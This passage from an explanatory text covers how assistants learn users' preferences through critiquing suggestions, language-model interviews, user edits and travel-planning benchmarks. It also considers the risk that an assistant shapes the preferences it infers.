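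In *example critiquing*, the program shows real options and the user says what is wrong with them, in any order. The program adds each criticism to an explicit model of her preferences. But if every option closely matches what she has already said, she may never think of her other preferences. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life will see only heavy models and may not realise that she could ask for a light one.

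Viappiani and colleagues therefore added suggestions, which are options that would become the best choice if the user had one preference she had not mentioned. They tested this with 40 students looking for housing. One group searched first without suggestions and then with them, and the other group did the reverse. Afterwards, all the students read the full list of about 100 homes and picked the one they liked best.

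| | First search found the best home | Second search found the best home |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

The first searches give the fairest comparison, because nobody had yet practised. Students found their favourite 72% of the time with suggestions and 45% without, although the groups were small. The second group's later result suggests that practice alone does not explain the first group's improvement. Students also stated more preferences with suggestions, an average of 5.8 compared with 4.8 without.

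### Interviews by language models

An assistant can also learn people's preferences through conversation. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for up to five minutes and then predict their answers to new cases. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. The study divided its 388 participants among several methods and three subjects: articles they might read, rules for valid email addresses, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread.

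The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six or seven out of ten comparisons, depending on the measure. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every comparison, though the difference was not statistically significant for the moral question. People found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs people wrote than with no information. The difference may have been chance, but some people had described rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer can catch such a mistake by asking about the exception.

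The travel consultant in *Wide-Horizon Thinking and Simulation-Based Evaluation for Real-World LLM Planning with Multifaceted Constraints* (2025) asks about six aspects of a trip, writes a profile of the traveller and shows it to her so that she can correct false conclusions before the program acts on them. She can probably correct "prefers modern hotels" more reliably than "would pay $300 to avoid a connection", so the program should present the second claim as a choice between two flights.

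### Edits, and wishes that get lost

Once the assistant has proposed a plan, every change she makes is new evidence about her preferences. Suppose that, based on her bookings, the assistant assigns an 80% probability to her valuing an avoided connection at $300 and a 20% probability to her valuing it at only $100. It proposes a direct flight for $200 extra, and she switches to the connecting flight. With a weight of 0.01 per dollar, the logit model gives that switch a probability of 27% if the value is $300 and 73% if it is $100. The probability of the $300 value therefore falls from 80% to about 60%, as one edit should lower it without erasing the evidence from years of bookings.

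If she leaves the flight alone, the program learns less, because she may not have looked at it. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of planning for several people, treats silence similarly. Under its instructions, the assistant raises a person's budget from 1,500 to 1,800 if they agree to the change, but keeps the old figure if they don't reply. The instructions also weight preferences by wording, so "never" counts twice as much as a milder objection. She may still relax a limit that sounded firm once she sees what it rules out.

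Current systems struggle to keep track of all this. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 153 conversations in which travellers changed their minds, made conflicting requests or ran into bad weather and closures. The models often lost track of earlier wishes as the conversation went on. Many of their plans were feasible but exhausting, and did not suit the traveller's profile.

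The models had received that profile at the start, so better inference from behaviour would not have fixed those failures. However, the travellers were simulated, and nobody took the trips. Other language models judged how tiring or rushed each plan would feel, and people checked a sample of those judgements.

### When the assistant changes the preference

An assistant that helps someone discover a preference may also be creating it. In the housing study, students chose homes that cost 570 Swiss francs on average with suggestions and 532 without. Viappiani and colleagues read the higher rent as a sign of satisfaction, since people pay more only for what they like better. But a website designed to raise rents could produce the same pattern by suggesting expensive homes with attractive kitchens. The students' later search through the full list is better evidence that the suggestions helped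 them. Of the 10 students in the first group who changed their choice after seeing suggestions, eight said the new choice was better.

Li and colleagues looked for such an effect by comparing the final answers of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph. They found no difference overall. This is somewhat reassuring about a five-minute conversation, but a comparison between groups could have missed changes that went in opposite directions. The result also provides little evidence about an assistant that someone uses for years.

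Li and colleagues cite earlier work on a related risk, that a learning system can make people's behaviour easier to predict by changing it. If the traveller takes direct flights because the assistant always lists them first, her bookings will show a growing preference for direct flights. The assistant will then treat those bookings as confirmation, unless it sometimes changes the order in which it lists flights.
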